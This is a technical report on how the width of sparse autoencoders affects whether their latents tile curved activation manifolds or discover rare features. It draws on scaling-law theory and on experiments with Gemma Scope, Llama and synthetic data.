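Zaher and colleagues did vary the width, training TopK SAEs with k = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 latents on 150 synthetic manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Each manifold had between 4 and 16 dimensions, and its points varied in distance from the origin. The SAEs reconstructed the 13 exactly flat manifolds almost perfectly, with a normalised error below 0.00002. This fits the basis solution, since 32 active latents are more than enough to span 16 dimensions.

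The other manifolds were curved. Among those with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variance in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone for 9%. Curvature mattered more for the error that remained at 4,096 latents, accounting for 51% of the variance, compared with 23% for dimension. Zaher and colleagues argue that, at a fixed k, curvature can set a floor below which adding latents cannot reduce the error. That can't be strictly true, because a wide enough dictionary could hold a direction close to every point on the manifold. They are more cautious about the experiment, treating the error at the largest width only as a proxy for this floor.

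These results show that a TopK SAE can keep benefiting from extra latents on manifolds whose points vary in radius. They don't isolate the effect of the radius, because Zaher and colleagues did not compare each manifold with a fixed-radius version or train ReLU SAEs on the same data. The direct test would be to train TopK SAEs, with k below the number of dimensions, on the hollow spheres and thick shells that Michaud and colleagues used.

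### Manifolds that ripple

Spheres and shells occupy few dimensions. Michaud and colleagues say they are unsure what would happen on a manifold that is intrinsically low-dimensional but ripples through many other dimensions, such as a one-dimensional curve that keeps bending in new directions. A basis for such a curve needs latents for every dimension the curve passes through, so many would be active at each point, whereas tiling needs only a few. Ripples should therefore favor tiling more, and they might let it continue even when the radius varies.

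The curved manifolds in Zaher and colleagues' experiment are a mild version of this. Each is a flat sheet plus 256 smooth waves, each pushing the sheet in its own random direction. To follow both a d-dimensional sheet and its bends to second order, an SAE may need up to d + d(d + 1)/2 active latents. That is 27 for a six-dimensional sheet and 35 for a seven-dimensional one, so a limit of 32 would first be too low at seven dimensions. It is still unknown how ripples like these affect ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the designs that stopped tiling on thick shells.

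## What happens when manifolds and rare features compete for latents?

If tiling a manifold keeps lowering the loss, an SAE may tile it with latents that could have represented rare features. To work out how an ideal SAE would divide its latents, Michaud and colleagues adapt a calculation from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024). Brill developed it to explain why the error of ordinary neural networks falls as a power law as they grow. The calculation relies on an older argument about how quickly a network can learn a function on a single manifold.

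### How fast a network learns one manifold

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that a network maps its inputs onto a manifold of d dimensions, usually far fewer than the inputs have, and then approximates a function on that manifold piece by piece. Covering the manifold with pieces of width s takes about m = s^−d pieces, so halving the width takes 2^d times as many.

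If the network predicts one constant value on each piece, its error is proportional to s and its squared error to s², which is m^(−2/d). A network with ReLU units can fit a sloping plane to each piece. For a smooth function, the error is then proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴, or m^(−4/d). Sharma and Kaplan assume the number of pieces is proportional to the number of parameters, so the loss should fall with network size as a power law with an exponent of about 4/d.

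They tested this by training "student" networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 input features. They measured d separately, from the distances between neighbouring activation vectors in the students' last hidden layer. Across the teachers, d was close to 4 divided by the scaling exponent, as predicted. The match was also good for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, where 4 divided by the exponent was about 18 and the measured dimension was about 17. It was poor for GPT-type language models, where 4 divided by the exponent was about 53 and the measured dimension was at least 90.

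The language-model result is consistent with the theory, because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent. A function with a simple structure can be easier to learn than its dimension implies. In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), the journal version of the paper, Sharma and Kaplan added the outputs of teachers that each depended on separate inputs. The scaling exponent followed the dimension of the largest component, not the total, as expected if the student learns each component separately. When separate losses are added, the one that falls most slowly eventually determines the slope of the total loss. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the piecewise argument to training data, since extra examples also divide the manifold more finely.

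The n^(−2/(d−1)) rate for ideally tiling a sphere follows the same pattern. The sphere's surface has d − 1 dimensions, so this is the rate for constant pieces, with each decoder direction approximating the points around it. On this account, β is 2 divided by the manifold's intrinsic dimension, so a β below 0.5 requires a manifold of more than four dimensions, and a β of 0.05 would require 40.

### Brill's data clusters

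Brill asks what happens when the data contain many manifolds of very different sizes. In the theory, every possible input is a site on a high-dimensional grid, and two neighbouring sites are linked if the same function gives the right output for both. Linked sites form a cluster, and the network has to learn a separate function for each cluster, much as a language model needs different skills for writing sonnets and Python code. Brill assumes that the format of the inputs is unrelated to the structure of the task, so the links are effectively random.

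Physicists study random links of this kind as percolation. When links are rare, all the clusters are finite, and when links are common, one giant cluster dominates. At the threshold between the two, cluster sizes follow a power law. On a grid of six or more dimensions, the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^−2, and each cluster has a fractal dimension of 4. A cluster contributes to the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so α = 1 in the notation used for SAE features.

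When a network devotes n units of capacity to a cluster, the loss on that cluster falls as n^−(c/d). Here d is now the cluster's dimension, and c depends on the type of network. As in Sharma and Kaplan's argument, c is 2 for networks that fit constant pieces and 4 for those that fit linear ones. (Brill writes the dimension as D, but this report uses D for the discovery count.) Each new unit goes to the cluster where it lowers the total loss most. This is the largest cluster at first, but the gains there diminish until smaller clusters become worth learning.

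If c/d is much larger than α, the network learns each cluster quickly, and the loss depends on how many clusters it has learned. This limit is the quantization model of Michaud et al. (2023). If c/d is much smaller than α, most of the capacity goes to refining a few large clusters, and the loss falls at Sharma and Kaplan's rate. A ReLU network on data at the percolation threshold has c/d = 4/4 = 1, which equals α, so Brill's theory puts it on the boundary between the two regimes.

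Brill tested the mathematics on simulated clusters. Each dataset had 316 clusters of 300 to 30 million sites, and the target values came from a random walk through each cluster. The model was a form of nearest-neighbour regression that predicts the value of the closest training point, shrunk toward the average if that point is far away. This is a constant-piece method, so c/d = 2/4 = 0.5, and most of the capacity should go to the large clusters.

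With 500 units to allocate, Brill tried 2,000 random allocations that varied how steeply capacity fell with cluster rank and where it stopped. The best ones were close to the predicted optimum, which covers about 58 of the 316 clusters according to Brill's formula. Brill then fixed the allocation at the predicted optimum and measured how the loss fell as capacity grew. The curve matched the theory well over 50 random seeds.

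The test supports the allocation formula, but it does not show that training would find the optimal allocation, because Brill set the allocation by hand and told the model which cluster each point belonged to. Brill also had to fit a separate conversion factor between training points and units of capacity for each cluster, and these factors ranged from 1 to about 20. The test used no neural network and covered only one value of c/d.

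### Dividing latents among manifolds

Michaud and colleagues replace Brill's clusters with features and units of capacity with latents. They assume that feature frequencies follow p_i ∝ i^−(1+α), and that every feature has the same loss curve, L_i(n) = n^−β. The allocation problem is then:

minimise Σ_i p_i n_i^−β, subject to Σ_i n_i = N

If n_i can take any positive value, one more latent on feature i lowers the loss by about β p_i n_i^−(1+β). At the best allocation, this marginal gain is the same for every feature that has latents, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. The shared value μ is the Lagrange multiplier of the problem:

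β p_i n_i^−(1+β) = μ

Solving for n_i gives:

n_i = (β p_i / μ)^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

Common features get more latents than rare ones, and γ sets how steeply the number falls with rank. If the most common feature gets κ latents, feature i gets κ i^−γ. This drops to one latent at rank κ^(1/γ), and features beyond that rank get none. The cutoff rank is therefore the discovery count D, which makes κ equal to D^γ. Adding up all the latents gives:

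N = D^γ × (1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + D^−γ)

The outcome depends on whether the sum in brackets keeps growing as more features join it.

**When α is below β**, γ is less than 1 and the sum keeps growing, approximately as D^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The powers of D combine to give N ≈ D/(1−γ), or:

D(N) ≈ N (β − α)/(1 + β)

The number of discovered features, D, grows in proportion to the width, N. The loss from undiscovered features is proportional to D^−α, as in the discrete model, and the loss remaining on discovered features falls at the same rate. The total loss therefore falls as N^−α.

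The number of features discovered here grows in proportion to the number of latents, but at less than one feature per latent. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, the ideal rate for a circle, the SAE finds one feature for every two latents. With β = 1, it finds one for every four. The model approaches the discrete case, where D(N) = N, only as β becomes very large.

**When β is below α**, γ is greater than 1 and the sum approaches a constant Z, however many features join it. The most common feature then receives N/Z latents, a fixed share of the total at any width. The discovery count becomes:

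D(N) ≈ (N/Z)^(1/γ) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

The exponent is less than 1, so the ratio of features to latents falls toward zero as the SAE widens. The total loss follows N^−β because the loss on discovered features falls at that rate, while the loss from undiscovered ones falls faster, as N^(−α(1+β)/(1+α)).

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the slope that Michaud and colleagues measured on hollow spheres, then γ is about 1.43 and D(N) grows as N^0.7. An SAE a thousand times as wide then finds only about 126 times as many features (1,000^0.7). Z is about 2.94, so the most common feature takes 34% of the latents and the ten most common take 71%. An SAE with a million latents would find about 7,500 features, and one with a billion would find about 940,000, fewer than one per thousand latents.

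That slope probably understates β, because it includes the loss floor. The ideal tiling rates are 0.4 for a sphere in six dimensions and about 0.29 for one in eight. At those rates, tiling would still outpace discovery in the long run, but by much less. An autoencoder a thousand times wider would find about 630 or 370 times as many features, respectively, instead of 126.

When α and β are close, the model approaches its limiting behaviour very slowly. If both equal 0.5, D(N) grows roughly as N/ln N, and an SAE with a million latents finds about 84,000 features. At that width, the loss falls with a slope of about 0.4, although the limiting exponent is 0.5. Brill's theoretical curves show the same gradual crossover around c/d = α.

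### One manifold among discrete features

Because it may seem unrealistic to treat every feature as a manifold that can be tiled forever, Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature is a manifold, with loss n^−β when n latents are assigned to it. Every other feature is discrete, and one latent reduces its loss from 1 to 0. With α = 0.5 and β well below α, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents, about 97 million, went to the manifold.

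The same marginal-gain argument reproduces this result. If the manifold has n latents and the SAE has found D features, the next latent can lower the loss on the manifold by β n^−(1+β), or find a new feature worth D^−(1+α). At the best allocation these are equal:

β n^−(1+β) = D^−(1+α), with n + D = N

For N = 100 million, α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the solution is D ≈ 2.9 million. Michaud and colleagues describe β in the simulation only as much smaller than α, and its value can't be inferred from the result, because any β from about 0.025 to 0.1 gives 3 million to the nearest million. β = 0.05 is close to the worst case at this width. A much smaller β makes the manifold's loss curve so flat that extra latents hardly help, while with a much larger β, the first latents remove most of the loss.

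The same equation shows how the manifold's share grows with width, again for α = 0.5 and β = 0.05.

| Width (N) | Features found (D) | Share of latents on the manifold | Manifold's share of remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 65% | 95% |
| 1 million | 108,000 | 89% | 98.8% |
| 100 million | 2.9 million | 97% | 99.7% |

Once most of the latents represent the manifold, D(N) again grows as N^0.7, so a single manifold is enough to produce the same exponent as a model made entirely of manifolds.

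However, the simulation makes its manifold extremely common. If frequencies follow i^−1.5 from the first rank, the top feature accounts for 38% of all feature occurrences. Since a feature can occur at most once per token, the average token could then have at most 2.6 active features. SAEs trained on language models typically have dozens of active latents per token. Even if several of those latents represent the same feature, 2.6 seems too low.

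Suppose instead that 50 features are active on an average token. The most common feature can then make up at most 2% of occurrences, so the frequency curve has to be flatter at the top before it follows the power law. One simple option is to make frequencies proportional to (i + 24)^−1.5, where the most common feature is a manifold that is active on every token. With β = 0.05 as before, an SAE with 100 million latents would then find about 47 million features instead of 3 million.

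D(N) still eventually grows as N^0.7, but the manifold dominates only in a much wider SAE. Several very common manifolds would bring the number of features back down. So the simulation shows that one manifold can in principle take up most of an SAE's latents, but 3 million is not a realistic estimate of how many features an SAE with 100 million latents would find.

### Why the loss curve can't identify the cause

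In both versions of the model, the loss exponent is the smaller of α and β. A measured exponent e therefore has at least two explanations. Suppose e = 0.2:

- If α = 0.2 and β = 1, the loss reflects how quickly features become rare. A thousandfold widening finds about a thousand times as many features.
- If β = 0.2 and α = 1, the loss reflects how slowly tiling improves the common manifolds. D(N) grows as N^0.6, and the same widening finds about 63 times as many features.

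The loss curves have the same slope in both cases. The slope implies that neither exponent is below 0.2, but it puts no upper limit on α. If β = 0.2, a larger α brings the growth of D(N) closer to zero, so we can infer little about discovery from the slope.

Undiscovered features add a second term to the loss that falls at a different rate, so the exact shape of the curve holds more information in principle, but that term can be tiny. In the all-manifold example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, undiscovered features contribute only about 1.5% of the remaining loss at a million latents, even though more than 99% of the features that an SAE with a billion latents would find are still missing. A fit that also has to estimate a loss floor would be unlikely to detect such a small term.

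Language-model scaling is ambiguous in the same way. Sharma and Kaplan cite an exponent of about 0.076, which in their theory corresponds to a data manifold of about 53 dimensions. In the quantization model, the same exponent means that the frequencies of discrete skills fall as i^−1.076. Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge that their theory would be "tautological" for real data without a separate measurement of the manifold's dimension, so they measured it. SAE scaling needs the same kind of check, with α or β estimated from something other than the loss curve.

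### Where the model is weakest

The shared loss curve n^−β poorly describes how the first few latents reduce loss. At β = 0.05, twelve latents on this curve remove only 12% of the loss on a feature, compared with about 80% for a twelve-latent basis on a six-dimensional hollow sphere. The curve also equals 1 at n = 1, so taken literally, a feature's first latent does not reduce its loss. If latents are allocated in whole numbers, the best choice at β = 0.05 would be to give a newly discovered feature three at once, which is hidden when n_i is treated as continuous.

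These details change the number of features found, but not the limiting exponents. Suppose the first latent removes 80% of the loss on every feature, and the rest then falls as n^−0.05. This favors new features much more over further tiling, so an SAE with 100 million latents would find about 3.4 million features, compared with about 190,000 under the original curve. D(N) eventually grows as N^0.7 in both cases. The model's exponents are therefore more robust than its absolute feature counts, which should not be relied on.

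Real features also won't all share one β, and most of the latents eventually go to the manifold with the smallest β because its marginal gains shrink most slowly. This is the SAE counterpart of Sharma and Kaplan's finding that the largest component sets the exponent. How soon this manifold dominates depends on how common it is and how large its activations are. Reconstruction error is squared, so a feature with activations twice as large can contribute four times as much to it. Brill makes a similar simplification by assuming that all clusters have equally complex functions. For SAEs, α should describe how quickly frequency and activation size together fall with rank.

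The most consequential assumption is that tiling a manifold with more latents always reduces the loss further. The early plateau on thick shells contradicts this. If every manifold has such a plateau, common manifolds stop benefiting from more latents one after another, and additional latents can go to rarer features. In the long run, D(N) is again proportional to N, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α, even when β is below α.

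The plateau's position determines how many latents go to tiling. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE discovers about one feature for every five latents if the plateau is at 16 latents per feature, and about one for every fifty if it is at 10,000. An SAE could therefore discover features in proportion to its width while still using most of its latents for tiling.

A late plateau can also be hard to distinguish from no plateau. In the example with a limit of 10,000, even the most common manifold doesn't reach that limit until the SAE has about 30,000 latents, and less common ones need a much wider SAE. Over the widths that researchers can practically test, tiling could appear to continue indefinitely.

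The model also assumes that training finds the best allocation. Brill's derivation requires perfect optimisation and unlimited data, and Michaud and colleagues inherit both requirements. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs missed most features even in data without manifolds, so when an SAE finds far fewer features than it has latents, the cause could be failed training rather than tiling.

Trained SAEs may not have a well-defined n_i. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways in which SAEs tile manifolds. In "shattering", nearly separate sets of latents are active on different parts of the manifold, as in the allocation model. In "dilution", the active sets overlap heavily, but no compact group of latents accounts for the manifold. They also found that when few latents can be active at once, the same latents often serve several manifolds. This doesn't fit a budget in which each latent belongs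 to one feature. Even when a manifold has its own group of latents, researchers have to infer from the latents' activity which ones belong to it.

An SAE also can't learn a feature that never appears in its training tokens, however many latents it has. Brill's analysis of dataset size implies that the number of clusters seen at least once grows as the number of examples to the power 1/(1+α). With α = 0.5, ten times as much data makes only about 4.6 times as many features learnable. If researchers widen an SAE without training it on more data, feature discovery can slow for this reason even if every feature is discrete.

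## Are real SAEs in the tiling regime?

Whether tiling crowds out rare features depends on α, which describes how quickly features become rare, and β, which describes how quickly extra latents reduce the loss on a manifold. Nobody has measured either directly in a real network. Michaud and colleagues estimate α from public SAEs, but their main estimate conflicts with their definition of it. Later studies have found tiling in trained SAEs, but hardly any compare SAEs of different widths, so they don't show whether tiling takes up a growing share of latents.

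### Estimating α from latent frequencies

If each latent represented exactly one feature, we could estimate α from how often each latent fires. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents in Gemma Scope SAEs from most to least frequent and measured how quickly frequency fell with rank. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope on logarithmic axes was −0.74 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000. Under the one-to-one assumption, they inferred that α would be roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

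Their definition gives a different answer. They assume that feature frequencies follow p_i ∝ i^−(1+α), which has a slope of −(1+α). The measured slopes therefore imply:

1 + α = 0.74, so α = −0.26

1 + α = 0.57, so α = −0.43

The published range would be right if frequencies fell as i^−α, so the calculation appears to omit the 1 in the exponent. The latest version of the paper, from September 2025, still contains the discrepancy.

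The correction reverses the conclusion. An α of 0.5 to 0.7 would put SAEs in the tiling regime, because it is far above the β of 0.05 measured on hollow spheres. A negative α is below any positive β, which would put them in the discovery regime. With β = 0.05, the allocation model would then give one feature for every 2 to 3.5 latents.

But a negative α can't hold for an infinite list of features. With a slope shallower than −1, their frequencies would sum to infinity, whereas the average number of features active on a token must be finite. The curve must therefore steepen or stop at some rank. A slope this shallow also doesn't make the loss a power law in the number of latents. If there were M discrete features and the slope were −0.74 throughout, an SAE with N latents would leave about 1 − (N/M)^0.26 of the reducible loss.

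So the slopes support neither the original estimate nor the corrected one. The problem is more likely the assumption that each latent is one feature. Michaud and colleagues themselves warn that absorption, composed features and tiling could distort the relationship.

### How tiling changes latent frequencies

The allocation model predicts what the distortion from tiling should look like. What follows is a derivation from that model, not an experimental result.

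Suppose that every point on a manifold activates m latents, with the same m for every feature. Feature i occurs on a fraction p_i of tokens and has n_i latents, so each of its latents fires with an average frequency of:

f_i = m p_i / n_i

The best allocation makes n_i proportional to p_i^(1/(1+β)). Substituting this gives:

f_i ∝ p_i^(1 − 1/(1+β)) = p_i^(β/(1+β))

More common features are spread over more latents, so a latent's firing rate grows more slowly than the frequency of its feature. With β = 0.05, the firing rate scales as the feature's frequency to the power of about 0.048. If one feature is a million times as common as another, its latents fire only about 1.9 times as often.

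The Gemma Scope slopes are measured against latent rank, and a feature with many latents takes up many ranks. The table accounts for this and shows how far latent frequency would fall between ranks 100 and 10,000, assuming α = 0.5.

| Case | Fall with 16,384 latents | Fall with 32,768 latents |
|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| All manifolds, β = 2 | about 1,600-fold | about 1,600-fold |
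| All manifolds, β = 0.5 | 9-fold | 3-fold |
| All manifolds, β = 0.05 | 1.1-fold | none |
| Measured in Gemma Scope | 30-fold | 14-fold |

The measured falls are too small for one latent per feature, which would produce at least a hundredfold fall for any positive α. They are also too large for a model in which every feature is a manifold with β = 0.05, because nearly all latents would then fire about equally often.

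A β somewhat above 0.5 would fit better, but this comparison doesn't measure β. The true frequency curve must be flatter near the top, and ranks 100 to 10,000 may be too close to the top for the power law to hold. Absorption also makes the latents for broad features fire less often.

The difference in slope between the two SAEs is another sign that latents and features don't match one to one. If they did, the 10,000 most common latents in both SAEs would represent the same features, and the slopes would be equal. Tiling would make the wider SAE's curve flatter, as observed, but splitting a common discrete feature into narrower ones would too. The two SAEs may also differ in sparsity, which could affect the slopes.

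### Other estimates of α and β

Michaud and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate α that they call "highly speculative". In the quantization model, α equals the exponent of the power law by which a language model's loss falls as its number of parameters grows. Two earlier studies measured that exponent as 0.07 and 0.34, so the α for SAE features might lie in the same range. This estimate assumes that SAE features are the quanta in that model, and that the quantization model rather than Sharma and Kaplan's theory explains how language models scale.

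Even if α is between 0.07 and 0.34, that doesn't settle which regime applies. Both ends of the range are above the raw β of 0.05, which would mean tiling. But the ideal rates for hollow spheres are about 0.29 in eight dimensions and 0.4 in six. An α of 0.07 is below both, which would mean discovery, while 0.34 would mean tiling in eight dimensions and discovery in six. If manifolds stop benefiting from extra latents early because their activations vary in strength, SAEs would eventually be in the discovery regime whatever α is.

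The concept test on Claude 3 Sonnet gives another indirect estimate. The frequency cutoff fell roughly 11-fold with 11 times as many live latents. If SAEs are in the discovery regime, where the cutoff falls as N^−(1+α), this would put α close to 0. In the tiling regime, D(N) grows more slowly, and the cutoff falls as N^−(1+β) instead.

The cutoff therefore depends on the smaller of α and β, just as the loss exponent does. If the smaller one were 0.34, the cutoff should have fallen about 25-fold. If it were 0.05, the cutoff should have fallen about 12-fold, and the word counts are too rough to distinguish that from 11-fold. So the test suggests that one of the exponents is small, but it doesn't show which one.

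No one has estimated β for an individual manifold in a real network. Zaher and colleagues found that manifold geometry helps predict how fast loss falls with width at different layers of real models, but a layer's loss combines many features.

### Looking for nearly parallel latents

Another approach is to look for tiles in the decoder. When many latents crowd onto a low-dimensional manifold, each latent's decoder direction should be almost parallel to its nearest neighbour's. Their cosine similarity should then be close to 1, whereas directions at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0.

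Michaud and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour similarities for Gemma Scope SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Neighbours were much more similar than random directions would be, but few were nearly parallel. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. For an SAE with about 262,000 latents, that is at most 0.04% of them.

They examined these latents in one SAE of that size and found that the nearest neighbour of each was dead: it had not fired once in more than 250 million tokens. The pairs were therefore not dividing a manifold between them. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold during training, until two latents came so close together that the sparsity penalty eliminated one. They did not check earlier stages of training to test this.

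They found more close neighbours in Inception-v1, an older image-recognition network. In an SAE with 7,680 latents trained on its mixed3b layer, a meaningful fraction of latents had a neighbour with very high similarity. This could be tiling or duplication. If two latents share a direction and each supplies half of its strength, the L1 penalty is the same as if one latent supplied all of it. An L0 penalty, which counts active latents, would be higher for two latents than for one. The Inception SAE used an L1 penalty and the Gemma Scope SAEs did not, so the difference may come from the training method rather than the networks.

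Checking which inputs the latents fire on would help separate these explanations, because duplicates fire on the same inputs while tiles fire on neighbouring parts of a manifold.

The absence of nearly parallel latents is also weak evidence against tiling, because a manifold can hold many latents that are not close together. On a circle, evenly spaced neighbours only reach a similarity above 0.97 once there are 26 latents. A sphere in three dimensions has room for roughly 240 latents before any two must be that similar. A similar packing estimate for a sphere in six dimensions gives about 100,000, several times as many latents as the narrower Gemma Scope SAEs have. A threshold of 0.97 can therefore miss tiling on high-dimensional manifolds, where tiling is most likely to compete with rare features.

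### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents fire together instead of where they point. A manifold's embedding dimension is the number of dimensions it spans, which is two for a circle. They say an SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of about that many latents can reconstruct every point on it to a chosen precision.

Otherwise the SAE tiles the manifold, either by shattering it among nearly separate latents or by dilution, where the active sets overlap. A diluted group has many more latents than the embedding dimension because several partly redundant latents cover each region.

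To tell these apart, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists originally developed to describe interacting magnets, to the latents' on-off patterns:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{a<b} J_ab s_a s_b + Σ_a h_a s_a)

Here s_a is +1 if latent a is active and −1 if not. The number h_a accounts for how often latent a fires overall. The coupling J_ab is positive if latents a and b tend to fire together after accounting for every other latent, and negative if one tends to exclude the other. Accounting for the other latents separates a direct relationship between two latents from one that arises only because both are related to a third.

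Each regime should leave a different pattern in the signs of the couplings within a manifold's group:

| Regime | Size of the group | Average sign of J within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the embedding dimension | Close to +1 |
| Shattering | Much larger | Close to −1 |
| Dilution | Much larger | Near 0, with both signs present |

They also prove that an SAE that reconstructs a manifold accurately must capture it if three conditions hold. The dictionary must contain a group of latents that exactly spans the manifold's subspace, and the similarity between any two decoder directions must be below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the embedding dimension. This limit is 1/3 for a circle (k = 2) and 1/11 when k = 6. The encoder must also solve for the latents step by step, which ordinary SAE encoders don't do. The result is therefore compatible with finding little capture in practice.

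### The synthetic benchmark

Bhalla and colleagues tested these definitions on their 48 synthetic manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments). They rescaled every manifold to the same average strength, since larger ones would otherwise dominate the loss. They then placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and trained the SAEs on two million points, each combining four manifolds.

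To measure capture, they took the points where a given manifold was present. They selected latents one at a time, each time choosing the decoder direction that explained the most of what the earlier choices had missed. They reconstructed the manifold from the selected latents alone, using the values the SAE had given them. If the SAE had captured a circle, two latents should be enough to reconstruct it.

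Capture worked best at intermediate k, and the Ising couplings separated the manifolds most clearly when k was between about 8 and 16. This range makes sense because the eight shapes each span one to four dimensions, so four of them together span about ten on average. At k = 10, an SAE has just enough active latents to use a basis for each manifold. A smaller k leaves too few latents for that, and a much larger k lets the SAE use redundant ones.

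*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of this work by the interpretability company Goodfire, places dilution conceptually between shattering and capture. But in the benchmark, dilution appeared at the highest values of k, above the range where capture worked best. So reducing sparsity further by raising k doesn't necessarily turn tiling into capture.

### Manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B

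Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries. They used five designs: a standard SAE with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the number of entries in the activation vector. Most had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active latents per token. The researchers trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, and in the main analysis they kept only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

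They looked for nine variables: colour, temperature, age, geographical location, day of the week, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. For most, they varied a value in a fixed sentence. For temperature, they used 150 different Fahrenheit readings for the weather outside. They recorded the activation at the last token and repeated the reconstruction test from the benchmark.

The SAEs did not capture the manifolds compactly. Averaged across manifolds and SAE designs, reconstruction kept improving as the test allowed more latents, and levelled off only when their number was well above the manifold's embedding dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the SAEs were in the dilution regime.

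Part of the excess can be explained without tiling, because a basis requires two latents per dimension. Even the most efficient SAE representation of a line therefore needs two. Goodfire's example is a temperature manifold with one latent for cold weather at one end and one for extreme heat at the other. Bhalla and colleagues describe that manifold as a line, so these two latents alone could be a basis for it. They would be evidence of tiling only if other latents covered the temperatures in between.

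The activation curves for years give better evidence. Different latents responded to different parts of the range, and their responses rose and fell smoothly and overlapped. Most SAEs had some latents for the decade and others for the last digit of the year. Each last-digit latent was active once every ten years, so it covered many separate places on the manifold. This code uses fewer latents than having one per year, since ten digit latents and twenty decade latents could distinguish 200 years. It also makes the number of tiles harder to define, because in the allocation model each latent covers one region.

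Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs of different designs divided the same manifolds differently. Their decoder directions agreed only weakly, but their latents' responses to points on a particular manifold agreed much more strongly. The SAEs had preserved similar information about position but split it among different latents, so the number of latents on a manifold could depend on the SAE's design, even for the same network.

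### Grouping latents by co-activation

To count a manifold's latents, we need to know which ones belong to it. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of identifying them: decoder similarity, the probability that one latent fires when another does, the correlation between their values, pointwise mutual information, and the Ising couplings. They took the three latents that best reconstructed each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and checked whether each measure grouped them correctly.

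The Ising couplings and the probability of firing together separated the manifolds most clearly. Decoder similarity and correlation did not recover the groups. This result further weakens the inference from decoder similarities in Gemma Scope, because latents can tile the same manifold without pointing in similar directions.

The comparison covers only nine latents, and the selection procedure probably put decoder similarity at a disadvantage. Before picking each new latent, the procedure removes the part of the manifold that earlier latents explain, so it favors latents that point in different directions, even if the SAE also has others that are nearly parallel. A fairer comparison would include every latent that fires on the manifold.

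The co-activation method can also find manifolds without a list of known variables. Bhalla and colleagues fitted the Ising model to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and grouped the latents that were strongly coupled. The groups included the known manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one that nobody had labelled in advance, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

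The method works less well in the dilution regime, where Bhalla and colleagues place real SAEs. Latents form clear groups when the couplings between them are strongly negative, as in a shattered manifold, or strongly positive, as in a captured one. Dilution mixes positive and negative couplings, which makes the groups less distinct. Bhalla and colleagues therefore also check that the values within each group vary along only a few dimensions, and they describe recovery as unreliable.

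### Does tiling grow with width?

There is good evidence that SAEs and their relatives tile some manifolds. Besides the Llama results, Gurnee and colleagues found ten overlapping latents for line position in Claude 3.5 Haiku. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same pattern in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B. T-Tech wrapped web documents into lines of up to 150 characters and ranked the latents of public SAEs by how much their average activation varied with position. Many of the top latents were active over a limited range of positions. One in Llama peaked near character 62, and one in Gemma near character 69. In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 latents covered almost the whole line.

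The pattern was less clean in GPT-2, where latents responded more at the edges of the line. GPT-2 models also placed line breaks correctly only 12–20% of the time, compared with 71–78% for Gemma 2 models, so a clear manifold may depend on whether the network has learned the task. T-Tech used one SAE per model and set the number of latents at 20, so the results don't show how many latents each manifold takes up.

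A separate claim is that tiling takes a growing share of latents. Testing this requires counting the latents on known manifolds in SAEs of several widths, and no published study appears to have done so. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of two widths but averaged the results, and comparing the widths might not have been reliable anyway. With k = 128, their wider TopK SAE explained 84.8% of the variance, while the narrower one explained 86.1%. With perfect training, the wider SAE would explain at least as much as the narrower one, so it probably needed more training. Neither of the wider TopK SAEs met the 85% threshold for the main analysis.

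In theory, splitting should continue as long as width increases. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies an ideal SAE with an L1 penalty and no restriction on its encoder. In the limit of very large width, the best dictionary gives a separate latent to each ray in the data (a direction at any strength). Variation in strength therefore doesn't prevent tiling when the encoder is ideal. But Dorrell's proof of the limit uses a version of the problem that needs up to M(M + 1)/2 latents for M data points. For a million activation vectors, that is about 500 billion latents, so the result doesn't predict how much tiling happens at practical widths.

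The same theory predicts splitting for features that aren't manifolds. Dorrell's example is a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. Wider SAEs replace this latent with separate ones for base64's digits, its letters and the parts that encode ordinary text. So finding more latents for a concept in a wider SAE doesn't by itself show that the concept is a manifold.

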